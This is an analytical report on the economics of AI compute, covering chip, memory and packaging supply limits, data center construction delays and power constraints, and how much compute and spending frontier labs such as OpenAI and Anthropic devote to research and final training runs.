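More spending buys more compute only if suppliers can make more chips. Fortune (2026) notes that a new chip factory can cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, and that manufacturers expand cautiously because they could be left paying for unused factories if demand collapses. There is little spare capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon already used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and of its most important type of advanced packaging.

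The number of extra chips that extra spending buys depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. If this elasticity is e, the quantity sold is proportional to spending raised to the power e/(1+e). When e is 0, doubling spending only doubles the price. When e is 1, it buys 41% more chips at a 41% higher price, and when e is 4, it buys 74% more chips. Supply responds more over several years than over several months, so a sudden surge of money buys less compute than the same amount committed in advance.

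People most often look for this effect in memory. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, with a plausible range of 54% to 73% for the later figure. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. But a rising share is weak evidence of rising prices, since newer chips also carry more memory. What happens in 2026 is the clearer test. Digital Today reports that Epoch AI expected memory's share to rise further if supplies tightened and prices went up.

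Even a large rise in memory prices need not raise chip prices much. Buyers paid about $196 billion for AI chips in 2025, nearly four times the $52 billion spent on components. The difference also covers design, testing and other costs, and the two totals include slightly different sets of chips, but the gap still suggests that suppliers' margins are very large. On these figures, memory makes up about 17% of what buyers pay, so if its price doubled and suppliers passed on only the added cost, chips would cost about 17% more.

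Those margins are also why companies design their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. The estimate uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside customer would pay but is the relevant cost for Google's own use. Switching to its own chips therefore gets Google more compute from the same budget. The shift is substantial. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

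When chips are scarce, labs that rent them pay more per hour. If the price of a chip-hour rises by 30%, a fixed budget buys 23% fewer hours. Higher rents may encourage cloud companies to build more capacity, but in the short run they mainly affect who gets the existing chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply it only 3.4-fold. Epoch AI considered both estimates highly uncertain, but expected such a gap to raise the price of access to the best models.

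Compute kept getting cheaper until at least the end of 2025, despite higher spending. The H100's estimated price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, and Blackwell chips were better value still. However, Epoch AI's price series ends before 2026 and uses a single price for most chips throughout their sales run, so it would miss later increases. 2026 may have been worse. If new compute kept growing 2.5-fold while hyperscaler capex rose by the estimated 87%, each dollar of capex bought only about 34% more compute than the year before. Higher prices could explain that, but so could the wait for Rubin or heavier spending on buildings.

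### Why peak speed mismeasures useful capacity

All these growth rates are based on peak operations per second. Real workloads rarely reach that peak, and some aren't limited by arithmetic speed.

To run a language model, a chip first processes all the tokens (short pieces of text) in the prompt at once. Arithmetic speed usually limits this stage. The chip then generates the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it must again fetch the model's internal settings from memory, along with stored results for the text so far. This stage is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data to and from memory.

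Epoch AI modeled a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion internal settings. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. With B users served together, the two workloads take about:

arithmetic: 1.5 × B milliseconds

moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The rack can do arithmetic and move data at the same time, so the slower task determines how long each step takes. With 100 users, the arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and moving the data takes 919, so faster memory would help but doubling the chips' peak arithmetic speed would not. Arithmetic becomes the limit only above about 870 users. When Epoch AI compared its model with 111 real test runs, it found that chips achieved about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their stated bandwidth, which makes memory an even tighter constraint than it would be at the stated speeds. Operators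 can ease this constraint by using a small model to draft several tokens, which the main model then checks together.

AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, depend on memory even more. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark from agents' coding work, which it describes as having long contexts and heavily reusing text that the model has already processed. Reuse saves arithmetic, but the stored results take up memory and the chip has to keep reading them.

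Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch introduced in November 2026. The index adds memory and communication between chips to the usual count of operations. The world's capacity to run agents, measured by this index, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. An average unit of peak compute could therefore handle about 77% more agent work than a year earlier.

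Tests on whole systems can show much larger gains than the 2.3-fold rise in peak performance per dollar from the H100 to the GB300. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis counts how many coding agents a system can run per megawatt at an acceptable speed. NVIDIA reported that its GB300 system ran up to 20 times as many as the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100. This result comes from NVIDIA, which sells the system, and is per megawatt rather than per dollar, so it can't replace the 2.3-fold figure, but it suggests that figure understates the improvement for agents.

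The initial training of a model on existing text processes many tokens in parallel, much like reading a prompt, so the 2.6-fold growth in raw compute is probably the better guide for it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on graded tasks, benefits more from better memory because the model has to write out long attempts. Two labs with the same number of H100-equivalents can therefore have quite different useful capacity, depending on which chips they bought and what they use them for.

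## Power, chips and construction: delays between investment and working compute

Large AI data centers typically take one to four years to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives build times of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites Epoch AI was then tracking. Neither figure includes the time a developer needs to find land, get permission and secure power.

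### One project from start to finish

At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe constructs the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. In December 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the city and county approved a $2.4 billion campus there for Lancium, an energy infrastructure company with plans for bitcoin mining, according to State of the Division's *Abilene Gives Warm West Texas Welcome to Lancium* (2021), a blog post quoting the city's announcement. The campus would start at 200 megawatts, with room to grow beyond a gigawatt. A 200-megawatt substation, which connects the site to the grid, followed in 2022. When Crusoe needed somewhere to put AI chips, the site therefore already had local approval and a substation.

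| Stage at Abilene | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Local approval to land clearing | December 2021 to May 2024 | 29 months |
| Land clearing to first chip deliveries | May 2024 to June 2025 | 13 months |
| First chip deliveries to Building 1 fully running | June to September 2025 | 3 months |
| Other seven buildings | September 2025 to November 2026 | 13 months |
| On-site gas plant, from permit application to apparent completion | January 2025 to March 2026 | 14 months |

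The building dates come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which combines satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. The gas plant's application date comes from Lockwood. Some dates are estimates. Epoch AI estimated that the last two buildings would be finished in November 2026 by assuming that they would take as long as an earlier one.

The first building provided about 127,000 H100-equivalents, an eighth of the campus's final capacity, 16 months after land clearing began. The whole campus took 29 months and cost about $31 billion. Crusoe started building before it had all the money. It secured $15 billion of project financing in May 2025, a year into construction, and could do so only because a customer with a strong credit rating had signed a 15-year contract, according to TBPN Digest's *Crusoe Energy secures $15B financing for 1.2 GW Abilene data center campus*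 (2025).

Crusoe aimed for record speed but missed its schedule. TechRepublic's *Stargate's First AI Data Center in Texas* reported that the first two buildings would open in the first half of 2025 and the other six by mid-2026. Building 1 was about three months late and Building 2 about six. Buildings 3 and 4 met the mid-2026 deadline, but Oracle did not deliver the next two until September 2026.

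Outsiders can easily miss such delays. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above in March 2026, and Epoch AI had assumed they were running from the start of April. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a post by Oracle in late April implied otherwise, so Epoch AI moved its estimate for those buildings to late May and its estimate for the last two buildings from July to November.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has built faster. Its first Colossus data center, in Memphis, took 122 days, although xAI says it had been told to expect 24 months. The investment firm BOND notes that xAI put it in a former Electrolux factory, which saved it from having to construct a building. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell* puts the time from installing racks to training at 19 days.

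At Colossus 2, also in Memphis, xAI again started with an existing building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that land clearing began in February 2025 and the first cluster was working by October, less than eight months later. By June 2026 the site could supply 946 megawatts to its servers. This was also slower than expected, as Quartz (2026) reported a projection of 12 months to reach a gigawatt, but after 13 months the servers had only about half that much power.

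Installation is a small part of the total delay and has become faster. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months to go from delivery to earning money, and Epoch AI noted that this was down to weeks by late 2025. When the world's stock of compute is tripling every year, installing every chip two months sooner would raise the amount running by about 20%. That gain happens only once, and only if a powered building is ready for the chips. For buildings still under construction, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for interior work, racks and networking.

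The industry-wide lag between a chip's sale and its use is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, an estimated 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if that lag was three months, or about 12 million if it was six.

### Memory, wafers and packaging

An AI chip needs three scarce things: a processor made with the most advanced manufacturing process available, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging to join them. A factory prints the processor on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and another company supplies the memory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes processors for Nvidia, AMD and many others, and also does much of the packaging with a process called CoWoS.

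| Input | Supply in late 2026 | Lead time | Planned expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging (TSMC) | About 130,000 wafers a month | 6–9 months for equipment, 3 years for a new plant to reach full output | At least 200,000 a month in 2027, 260,000 by 2028 |
| Leading-edge wafers (TSMC) | Short supply of both newest processes | At least 14 months for a newly announced factory | Output of the newest process to double in 2027 |
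| HBM (SK hynix and Samsung) | Samsung sold out for 2027, SK hynix effectively sold out through 2029 | Shortage expected until 2030 | New SK hynix factory at Yongin, South Korea |

Packaging has the clearest expansion plan. The figures for 2026 and 2028 come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). The 2027 figure, from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026), is industry talk rather than a company forecast. Output would rise 54% from 130,000 wafers in 2026 to 200,000 in 2027, so each wafer would have to carry about 62% more compute for the compute in newly sold chips to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Better chip designs can provide some of that, but HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026) notes that larger chips with more memory also slow the packaging machines down. TSMC is considering raising its packaging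 prices by up to 20%, according to supply-chain reports described in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, but the company has not confirmed this.

Wafer supply is harder to expand, and hyperscalers have raised their budgets much faster than TSMC, their most important supplier, can add factories. TSMC told investors in October that it expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, and that its total capacity had historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year (박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*). It is now building much faster. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, described nearly 25 projects under way, including a second Arizona factory due to start production in the third quarter of 2027 and a newly announced one in Taiwan due in the first half of 2028, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*. TSMC also plans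 to double output of its newest process, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. Its capex for 2026 is $60–64 billion, about a twelfth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend combined.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the first bottleneck. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that SK hynix, a leading supplier, said on an October call that customers wanted more than twice what it could deliver, and that signed contracts and current negotiations together covered its output through 2029. Samsung had already sold its 2027 supply and was still receiving requests for more, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

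Sellers benefit from talk of scarcity, but buyers are also acting on it. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that long-term agreements cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028. SK hynix says these agreements usually last five years and include deposits. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 328% higher than a year earlier, with an operating margin of 80%. Output cannot have grown nearly that fast, so much of the extra revenue came from higher prices. SK hynix expects the demand that suppliers can meet for DRAM, the broader type of memory that includes HBM, to grow by only about 25% in 2027. HBM supply can grow faster if manufacturers make less of other memory.

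Chip designers can adapt to limited memory supply to some extent. After reports that a large customer, apparently Nvidia, was switching from 12-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones, SK hynix explained that shorter stacks let customers build more AI systems from a limited supply of memory. That raises the count of H100-equivalents more than it raises capacity for memory-intensive work such as running AI agents.

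### Can money buy a way round the power shortage?

Many in the data center industry consider power the main constraint. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites an average wait of four years for power in the United States, compared with 18–24 months to build a data center's shell in most markets. In slides filed with the Texas utility regulator, Lancium described the state's existing transmission system as "sold out" and said new requests for large connections were more than 13 times the approvals. Lancium sells sites that already have connections, so it has a commercial interest in describing them as scarce. Developers may also request power for projects they never start.

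The opposing argument is that a rich enough company doesn't have to wait. xAI initially brought in its own generators and batteries. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, lists about 1,140 megawatts of rented turbines, $430 million of Tesla batteries bought in 2025 and an order for another 1.9 gigawatts of large gas turbines. In 2025, Crusoe announced access to 4.5 gigawatts of gas power, according to Data Center Frontier's *Crusoe Adds 4.5 GW Natural Gas to Fuel AI*. Developers also choose locations for their power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that many of the largest American sites are being built in the Midwest and South, where gas is plentiful and rules are lighter, because distance from users matters surprisingly little.

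A developer that already has its chips should accept very expensive power rather than wait four years for cheap power. At a typical one-gigawatt site, servers cost more than eight times as much per year as electricity, so doubling the price of electricity for a year would cost about as much as leaving the servers idle for six weeks.

Better chips also let compute grow faster than power. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubled every seven months, while the record for power doubled every ten. If both trends continue, compute per megawatt at the largest sites will improve by about 40% a year.

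But generating power on site may not work for every company at once. xAI's rentals made up two-thirds of its main turbine supplier's order book. Higher demand for turbines means longer waits for other buyers, and on-site plants still need permits, fuel and electrical equipment. Abilene's 360-megawatt gas plant took about 14 months from permit application to apparent completion and serves as backup. The campus relies on a 1.2-gigawatt grid connection, according to Crusoe (2025), and needed a second, much larger substation, which looked complete only in July 2026.

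Grid and on-site power both need transformers, which change the voltage of the supply. Transformers were scarce enough in 2025 that Crusoe began making some of its own electrical switchgear. Shortages of electricians and other skilled workers are harder to measure, because they slow construction rather than delay an order with a delivery date. They also limit every workaround, including on-site turbines, which need electricians to wire them.

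For now, chip supply seems to limit the world's total working compute more than power does. When TSMC plans capacity, it considers the construction, power supply and finances of its customers' data centers, and it sent a team to the United States to check. It still found more demand than it could supply. SK hynix expects cloud companies to more than double their secured power in 2027, while raising capex by over 60%. Both are chip companies, and a power company might disagree. But if power were the tighter limit, unused chips should be piling up and chip prices should be falling. Power still determines where companies build and how soon each site opens, and it could become the main limit if chip supply catches up.

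### Local opposition

Residents can stop a project at the first stage. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire (2026), in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, reported CNBC's count of 41 measures to restrict construction across 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents in Harwood and elsewhere cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

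These votes will hardly affect compute in 2027, because developers have already started most of the sites that will open by then. They could matter from about 2028. A developer that loses a site has to repeat the search for land, permission and power, though it can avoid much of the delay if it has another site ready.

Opposition in Memphis changed where xAI generated its power but did not delay its compute much. The company's turbines there led to protests over air quality and legal action by environmental and civil rights groups. In July 2025 xAI bought a former power plant across the state line in Mississippi, where regulators let it run turbines for a year without a permit, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. The turbines were six miles from Colossus 2, whose first cluster was running by October. This workaround depends on a neighboring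 jurisdiction that will accept the turbines, and the November results suggest that such jurisdictions may become harder to find.

### How much capacity arrives late

Announced opening dates are a poor guide to how much capacity will open. SynMax, which sells data on construction projects, counted nearly 600 data center projects, totaling over 30 gigawatts, that were originally due to open in 2026. It later estimated that about 200 projects and 10 gigawatts were likely to open that year. SynMax has a commercial interest in showing that official schedules are unreliable, and its count includes ordinary data centers. Even so, a two-thirds shortfall is much worse than the delays of three to six months at Abilene, probably because many of the projects that dropped out of the 2026 estimate had not started construction.

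Even the largest buyers face delays. Microsoft made a $5 billion cut in October, equal to 3% of its 2026 capex plan, or roughly the cost of 130 megawatts of complete data center. Fitzgerald attributes the cut to late deliveries from outside suppliers, but Microsoft has not specified whether those suppliers were short of chips, power or finished buildings.

### From 2026 spending to 2028 models

Microsoft is also building next to the Stargate campus in Abilene, and the project shows how money spent in 2026 can lead to a model in 2028. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* shows crews still clearing the land in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the site will have 1.48 million H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2027, at a cost of $25.5 billion.

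If costs split as they do at a typical site, about $9 billion of this pays for buildings, power equipment and cooling, and about $16 billion for servers and networking. Suppose Microsoft spends the $9 billion in 2026 and the $16 billion in 2027, then uses the site to train a model. Suppose also that the main training run takes four months, and further training and testing take three more.

| Date | Milestone | Total spent | H100-equivalents running |
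|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Land clearing | Little | 0 |
| December 2026 | Buildings well advanced | $9 billion | 0 |
| December 2027 | Servers running | $25.5 billion | 1.48 million |
| April 2028 | Main training run ends | $25.5 billion | 1.48 million |
| July 2028 | Model released | $25.5 billion | 1.48 million |

The $9 billion raises Microsoft's capex in 2026 but does not contribute to any model released in 2026 or 2027. A six-month delay like the one at Stargate's second building would push the release to January 2029.

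Other sites have similar or longer timelines. Builders were working on the foundations of a Stargate site in Michigan in March 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects completion in the fourth quarter of 2028. Epoch AI expects the first phase of Hyperion, Meta's Louisiana project, to start running in January 2028.

The two-year lag does not apply to all spending. A server bought for a finished building can be working within weeks, and equipment now takes up most of Microsoft's capex. Most of that money should buy compute for models released in 2026 and 2027. Buildings started in 2026 mainly determine how many chips companies can install in 2028, and will be useful only if the companies can still afford to fill them.

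One benefit of waiting is that later buildings get newer chips. Microsoft's site should provide about 78% more compute per dollar than the Stargate campus next door, which filled up about a year earlier. A delayed project may therefore get more compute for its money if it has not already bought its chips.

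## What share of AI spending reaches frontier model development

At the end of 2025, probably about a fifth of the world's AI compute went to research at the five best-resourced frontier labs, and only about 2% went to the final training runs behind released models. These shares come from multiplying several estimates. Each row of the table covers only part of the row above it.

| | Share of the row above | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
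|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute running worldwide | | 16 million | 100% |
| Used by the five labs | 38% | 6.1 million | 38% |
| Used by them for research | about 55% | 3.4 million | 21% |
| Used by them for final training runs | about 10% | 0.3 million | 2% |

The 55% lies between OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures for 2025, and the 10% is OpenAI's figure for 2024. The other three labs may divide their compute quite differently, so the last row is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

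Comparing dollars instead of compute would give a misleadingly low share. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $23 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That is about 6% of hyperscaler capex for the year, yet by the end of the year the two labs were using about 18% of the world's running AI compute. The labs mostly rent their compute, so their bills cover one year's use, whereas capex includes the up-front cost of chips that will run for several years.

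### Who uses the world's AI compute

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five labs had less than half of the world's running AI compute and that OpenAI's share was 10–15%. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave separate estimates for each lab in September.

| End of 2025 | H100-equivalents, median | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
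| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| Sum of medians | 6.13 million | | 38% |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported because the company disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it used, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the power OpenAI added each year went to the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. If H100s made up 60% of that mix, measured by power, 100 extra megawatts meant 60 megawatts of H100s. Epoch AI then divided the power for each type of chip by the power one chip needs, including its share of the server and networking equipment, to get the number of chips.

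The estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips because, on Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of H100s provides about 690 H100-equivalents, while a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210. Epoch AI therefore had to estimate the deployment lag, the time between Nvidia recording a sale and the chip going into use. With a longer lag, fewer of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would have been GB200s. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the going price of a chip-hour. That gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power.

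The five labs probably had less than half of the world total, but the lag also makes that total uncertain. If the low estimate of 12 million H100-equivalents is right, they had roughly half.

The figure for Anthropic is less reliable because it comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI is not a neutral source on its closest rival. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, though the memo implies that Anthropic had almost three-quarters as much power. Its bill could be low for that much power because it uses many Amazon and Google chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's, and it may also have added most of its capacity late in the year. Two Amazon sites apparently built for Anthropic held a combined 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, so a total of around a million is at least plausible.

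Most of the compute outside the five labs is used for ordinary commercial work. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of that goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that pay to use its Gemini models. DeepMind shares the other half with recommender systems, the models that choose which videos, posts and advertisements people see. Meta owned about 10%, and outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest it was split evenly between frontier AI and recommenders. Meta has good reason to keep running recommenders, since it attributed much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook, and a 30% rise for Instagram videos, to AI recommendations. Smaller language-model developers, companies running openly available models, and developers of image, audio, biology and robotics models use much of the rest.

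A lab's compute total depends partly on accounting. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI neither paid for nor controlled, and counting those chips could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total. Anthropic's total already includes the equivalent compute at its cloud partners because Anthropic pays for it.

### How the labs divide their compute

Epoch AI estimated, from press reports of documents shown to investors, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference for customers. The research and development figure combines $3 billion for training with an assumed $2 billion for other research. The reports gave $1 billion for other research, with the cost spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI doubled it, guessing that this meant two years.

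Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to final training runs, probably most of it to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. With 65,000 chips, 120 days and $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $370 million. The other $4.5 billion or so paid for experiments, generating training data, and models OpenAI never released.

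One company in one year might be a fluke. But two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared that spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released:

cost of a run = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

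Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves, and the factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

| | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share | Final runs as a share of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | 9.6% |
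| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% | |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | 12.3% |

The dollar figures for Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai come from Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. The final-run shares for the two Chinese companies each cover twelve months, a slightly longer period.

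The differences between the final-run shares mean little. The estimates of utilization and chip prices could each easily be off by 40% or more, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo, its video generator. Without Hailuo's training runs, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a lower bound because the research total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's research total covers only rented compute, so counting its own hardware would lower its share.

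Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what works instead of discovering it themselves. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. At all three, however, final runs took less than a quarter of research compute spending, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others. Final runs probably took a larger share of the operations actually performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

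The published cost of training a model is a poor guide to the cost of developing it. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio of final-run spending to total research compute spending, a lab that spent $500 million on its final training run would have spent about $5 billion on research compute in total. How much the other $4.5 billion contributed depends on the returns to experiments.

OpenAI's cloud spending shifted toward inference in 2025. Its cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, and Epoch AI found that research and inference each took roughly half of the 2025 total. Spending on inference more than quadrupled, while spending on research compute rose by only about 60%. Research compute itself grew faster than that because compute became cheaper. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4.5-fold, and if it divided its chips in the same way as its spending, its research compute roughly tripled. The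 world's AI compute also roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI used a larger share of it than a year earlier, but the increase went to serving customers.

### What the 2025 and 2026 accounts add

*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public and that the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. It paid close to half of those costs, or roughly $17 billion, to Microsoft, which is near the reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. This is only a rough check, because OpenAI also rented cloud computing from other companies and may have paid Microsoft for other things.

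On these figures, research compute made up about 24% of OpenAI's total costs and about 42% of Anthropic's $9.7 billion, though the two totals may not include the same items. Most of each dollar invested in a frontier lab therefore goes to other things, such as salaries, marketing and serving customers.

Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026 to list its shares, and added third-quarter results a week later. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The quarterly compute costs below combine the $8.9 billion total with the growth rates in Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026).

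| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.7 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic calls the ratio of revenue to compute cost "compute efficiency" (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The ratio fell in the third quarter largely because Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under its multi-year deals. Compute made up about 56% of total operating expenses, which were $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

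The expense line covers research and inference together. Strauss and O'Reilly also criticized the filing for leaving out how many tokens Anthropic processes, what each one costs, and how much of its contracted capacity is in use. With those numbers, outsiders could estimate the cost of serving customers and subtract it from the total.

In 2025, serving customers cost Anthropic about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving customers would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is more than Anthropic's entire compute expense, so the cost per dollar of revenue must have fallen. If it fell to 50 cents, about $1.3 billion was left for research compute that quarter. If it fell to 20 cents, about $6.4 billion was left. Anthropic's research compute spending averaged about $1 billion a quarter in 2025, so it has probably risen, but on this evidence it could have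 grown by a third or sixfold. If research used some of the expensive short-term capacity, the amount of compute grew less than the spending.

### When the labs run out of share to gain

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's total. How long can a lab keep gaining share? The share after n years is:

share = starting share × (labs' growth factor ÷ world's growth factor)ⁿ

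Epoch AI worked through a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year. Setting the world's compute at 100 units in year 0 gives:

| Year | World | OpenAI and Anthropic | Everyone else | The two labs' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
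| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 580 | 36% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 2,980 | 63% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% |
| 6 | 72,900 | 81,920 | | impossible |

The two labs would have about 80% of the world's compute in five years and need more than all of it in the sixth. Growth in everyone else's compute would slow before then, from nearly tripling in the first year to 28% in the fifth. Google and Meta, which own many of the chips, would have to almost entirely stop expanding their recommenders, cloud businesses and own frontier labs. Long-term cloud contracts also tie up much of the remaining compute. The real limit on the two labs' share is probably well below 80%.

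The timing is sensitive to the growth rates. If the world's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have recently, the two labs reach 80% of it in about three years. If all five labs start with a 38% share and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they reach 80% in under three years.

Once their share stops rising, the labs' compute can grow only as fast as the industry's, which in this example means threefold a year instead of fourfold. To sustain fourfold growth while price-performance improves 45% a year, the whole industry would have to increase its spending about 2.8-fold annually, from $1 trillion in 2027 to nearly $8 trillion in 2029. A lab could delay the slowdown in research by moving chips from serving customers to research, but raising research's share from half of its compute to all of it would provide only a one-time doubling.

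Evidence from 2026 suggests that the two labs are still gaining share. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, and that Anthropic's compute expense in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times that of a year earlier, while hyperscaler capex is growing 87%. Some of the labs' spending growth reflects higher prices, since the cost of a chip-hour had risen by about 30% by May. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year, along with part of Colossus 2. This raised Anthropic's share without increasing the five labs' total.

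### Does serving customers also advance the frontier?

Counting only research compute may understate how much AI spending contributes to progress, because inference can help a lab build its next model too.

Revenue is the clearest route for AI spending to reach frontier model development. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, even after paying for research. In 2025, the company had lost more than its entire revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Sales growth also helps attract investment, since investors would be unlikely to back a company with about $895 billion of purchase commitments if its sales were flat. But this doesn't mean the research share is too low, because when a lab spends its revenue on research chips, those chips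 already count as research compute. Including the inference that earned the money would count the same contribution twice.

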